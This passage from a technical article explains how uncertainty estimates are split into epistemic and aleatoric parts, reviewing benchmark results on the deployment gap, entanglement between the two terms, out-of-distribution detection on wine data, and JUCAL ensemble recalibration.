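At each input, the reference posterior has a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. If the network predicts $\hat\mu$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

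$$\sigma^2 \;+\; \underbrace{v + (\hat\mu - m)^2}_{\text{true epistemic uncertainty}}$$

The variance $v$ is the error that would remain even with the best use of the training data. Wizgall and colleagues call $(\hat\mu - m)^2$ the *deployment gap*. It is the extra error from using this network's prediction instead of the best one, and it can come from an unsuitable prior, a network that cannot represent the function, or poor training.

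The spread between weight samples does not include the deployment gap. The four draws in the distance example have a mean of 2.2 metres and an epistemic term of 0.20. If the reference posterior has a mean of 2.7 and a variance of 0.10, the gap is 0.5² = 0.25 and the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. Adding half a metre to every draw would close the gap but leave the epistemic term at 0.20. If all four draws had been 2.2, the epistemic term would have been zero, but the gap would still have been 0.25.

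One could instead compare the epistemic term with the squared distance between the prediction and the function that generated the data, but this distance depends partly on chance. If one input has four times the expected squared error of another, and the errors are independent and normal with mean zero, the more uncertain input will still have the smaller error about 30% of the time. Even a perfect epistemic term could therefore correlate weakly with the actual errors.

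#### How well the methods did

Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods, among them deep ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 128 draws and a Laplace approximation of the last layer. They chose each method's settings by how well its total uncertainty fitted held-out outcomes, not by whether it split that uncertainty correctly. Averaged over the tasks, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 across methods. The correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the true noise variance ranged from 0.42 to 0.86.

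VLGP and SNGP-Het did best on both terms. VLGP uses one Gaussian process for the mean and another for the logarithm of the noise variance. SNGP-Het combines a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process in its last layer. It also limits the magnitude of the network's weight matrices (spectral normalisation), which helps keep distant inputs apart in the network's internal features. Without this limit, a network may give an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a training example, so the last layer cannot distinguish the two.

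Adding this constraint to four methods that compute the epistemic term from a single network's features raised their correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11. It made no difference for ensembles or dropout, whose epistemic terms come from disagreement between predictions. The random error from using only ten networks would also limit an ensemble's rank correlation to about 0.7, even if everything else were correct.

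For every method, the epistemic term followed the posterior variance $v$ more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, which includes the deployment gap. This is expected, since these terms measure only spread. They all agreed only weakly with the actual squared errors.

The ranking of the methods changed little with the noise pattern or data coverage. It changed somewhat more with the prior, and tree-based methods rose about four places when trees had generated the function. The best and worst methods were the same under all three priors.

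These results cover only regression, and the neural networks that generated outcomes were small. Rank correlation also does not measure the size of the terms, so the benchmark does not test what share of the uncertainty is epistemic.

#### How much entanglement is real

The true posterior variance and the true noise variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so correct terms should correlate too. Wizgall and colleagues therefore subtract the true correlation from the correlation between a method's two terms. A positive difference means that the method's terms are too closely related:

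| Method | Correlation between its terms | Difference from truth, posterior variance only | Difference from truth, with deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| NGBoost-NIG | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

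With posterior variance as the true epistemic uncertainty, the epistemic and aleatoric terms from deep ensembles were slightly less entangled than the true terms, and those from dropout were slightly more entangled. The differences were larger when the target included the deployment gap, because the gap made the true epistemic uncertainty less closely related to the noise. But VLGP's terms were more entangled than the ensemble's and still more accurate, so the method with the smallest difference from the true entanglement is not necessarily the best.

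NGBoost-NIG predicts both terms from one set of outputs instead of comparing weight samples, and obtains the epistemic term by dividing the aleatoric term by another output. The main part of its training loss depends on the overall predictive distribution, and different splits between the terms can produce the same distribution. In these tests, both terms ranked the inputs in almost the same order because the divisor had little effect on the ranking.

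The results make the entanglement look less severe than the earlier correlations of 0.78 or more did. They do not refute those correlations, which came from image classifiers and the entropy split, but they show that zero is not the natural baseline for judging such correlations.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A more common test is whether the epistemic term is higher for out-of-distribution inputs. As in the earlier detection tests, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Mucsányi and colleagues used mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs as the out-of-distribution inputs. The best detector measured how far an image's internal features were from those of the training classes, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of corruption.

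An epistemic term can succeed at detection without being correct. Wizgall and colleagues showed this with models trained on white wines, each described by eleven chemical measurements. They then tested how well the models' epistemic terms distinguished red wines from other white wines. Most red wines lie far from the white ones, and a simple measure of distance from the training data scored 0.98 on this task.

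The researchers then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The remaining red wines differed mainly in their combinations of measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. The scores were:

| Method | All wines | Equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
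| Laplace approximation | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

With all the wines, the methods ranked almost as they did in the main benchmark. The agreement was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means no association. With equal distances, it fell to between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

Even the correct posterior variance was a mediocre detector of red wine. On the tasks with a Gaussian-process prior, it was 1.36 times as high for the selected red wines as for the white ones, but it scored only 0.643, and the deep ensemble scored 0.645. A method with a much higher score would have detected red wine better, but its epistemic term would have been further from the correct variance.

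The ensemble reproduced the rise for red wines, while the terms from VLGP and SNGP-Het hardly rose or even fell. But among the white wines, VLGP followed the true posterior variance much more closely than the ensemble did. The choice of method might therefore depend on whether someone needs to know which familiar inputs lack data or wants to detect a new kind of input. This evidence comes from one change of dataset, with about 134 wines of each colour after selection.

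The experiment also shows a practical benefit of the split. For one version of the Laplace approximation, adding the aleatoric term to the epistemic term lowered the detection score on all wines from 0.950 to 0.619, because noisy white wines then looked as unusual as red ones.

### Recalibrating the two terms separately

When a test shows that predictions are too confident or too cautious, the usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by one constant. This can only raise or lower the total uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues object that an ensemble may predict too much noise while its members disagree too little, as often happens under strong regularisation.

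Their method, JUCAL, uses two constants. If network $m$ gives the class scores $f_m$ and the average over the networks is $\bar f$, the recalibrated prediction is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{m=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m-\bar f)}{c_1}\Big)$$

The constant $c_1$ raises or lowers every network's confidence, and $c_2$ increases or reduces the differences between networks. JUCAL chooses the pair that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data, without retraining the networks.

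Suppose two networks give a class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74. Setting $c_2 = 2$ changes the probabilities to 0.997 and 0.125, which lowers the average to 0.56. If both networks predict 0.88, their predictions stay the same. Temperature scaling strong enough to lower the average from 0.74 to 0.56 would also lower the 0.88 to 0.61.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of language models fine-tuned for text classification. Compared with existing calibration methods, it reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% and needed up to 20% fewer classes to include the right one with high probability. On most of the datasets, an ensemble of five models calibrated with JUCAL did better than an ensemble of fifty calibrated with temperature scaling.

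These gains are in the averaged prediction, which can improve without the split improving. For seafloor patch A, where two networks give reef probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, setting $c_2 = 0.5$ changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The epistemic term falls from 0.368 to 0.131 nats and the aleatoric term rises from 0.325 to 0.562, but the average probability stays at 0.5. A held-out label for that patch would give the same loss either way, so evidence for $c_2$ has to come from other inputs. Recalibration also cannot remove a deployment gap when all the networks agree on a wrong answer, because a spread of zero stays zero when multiplied by any constant.
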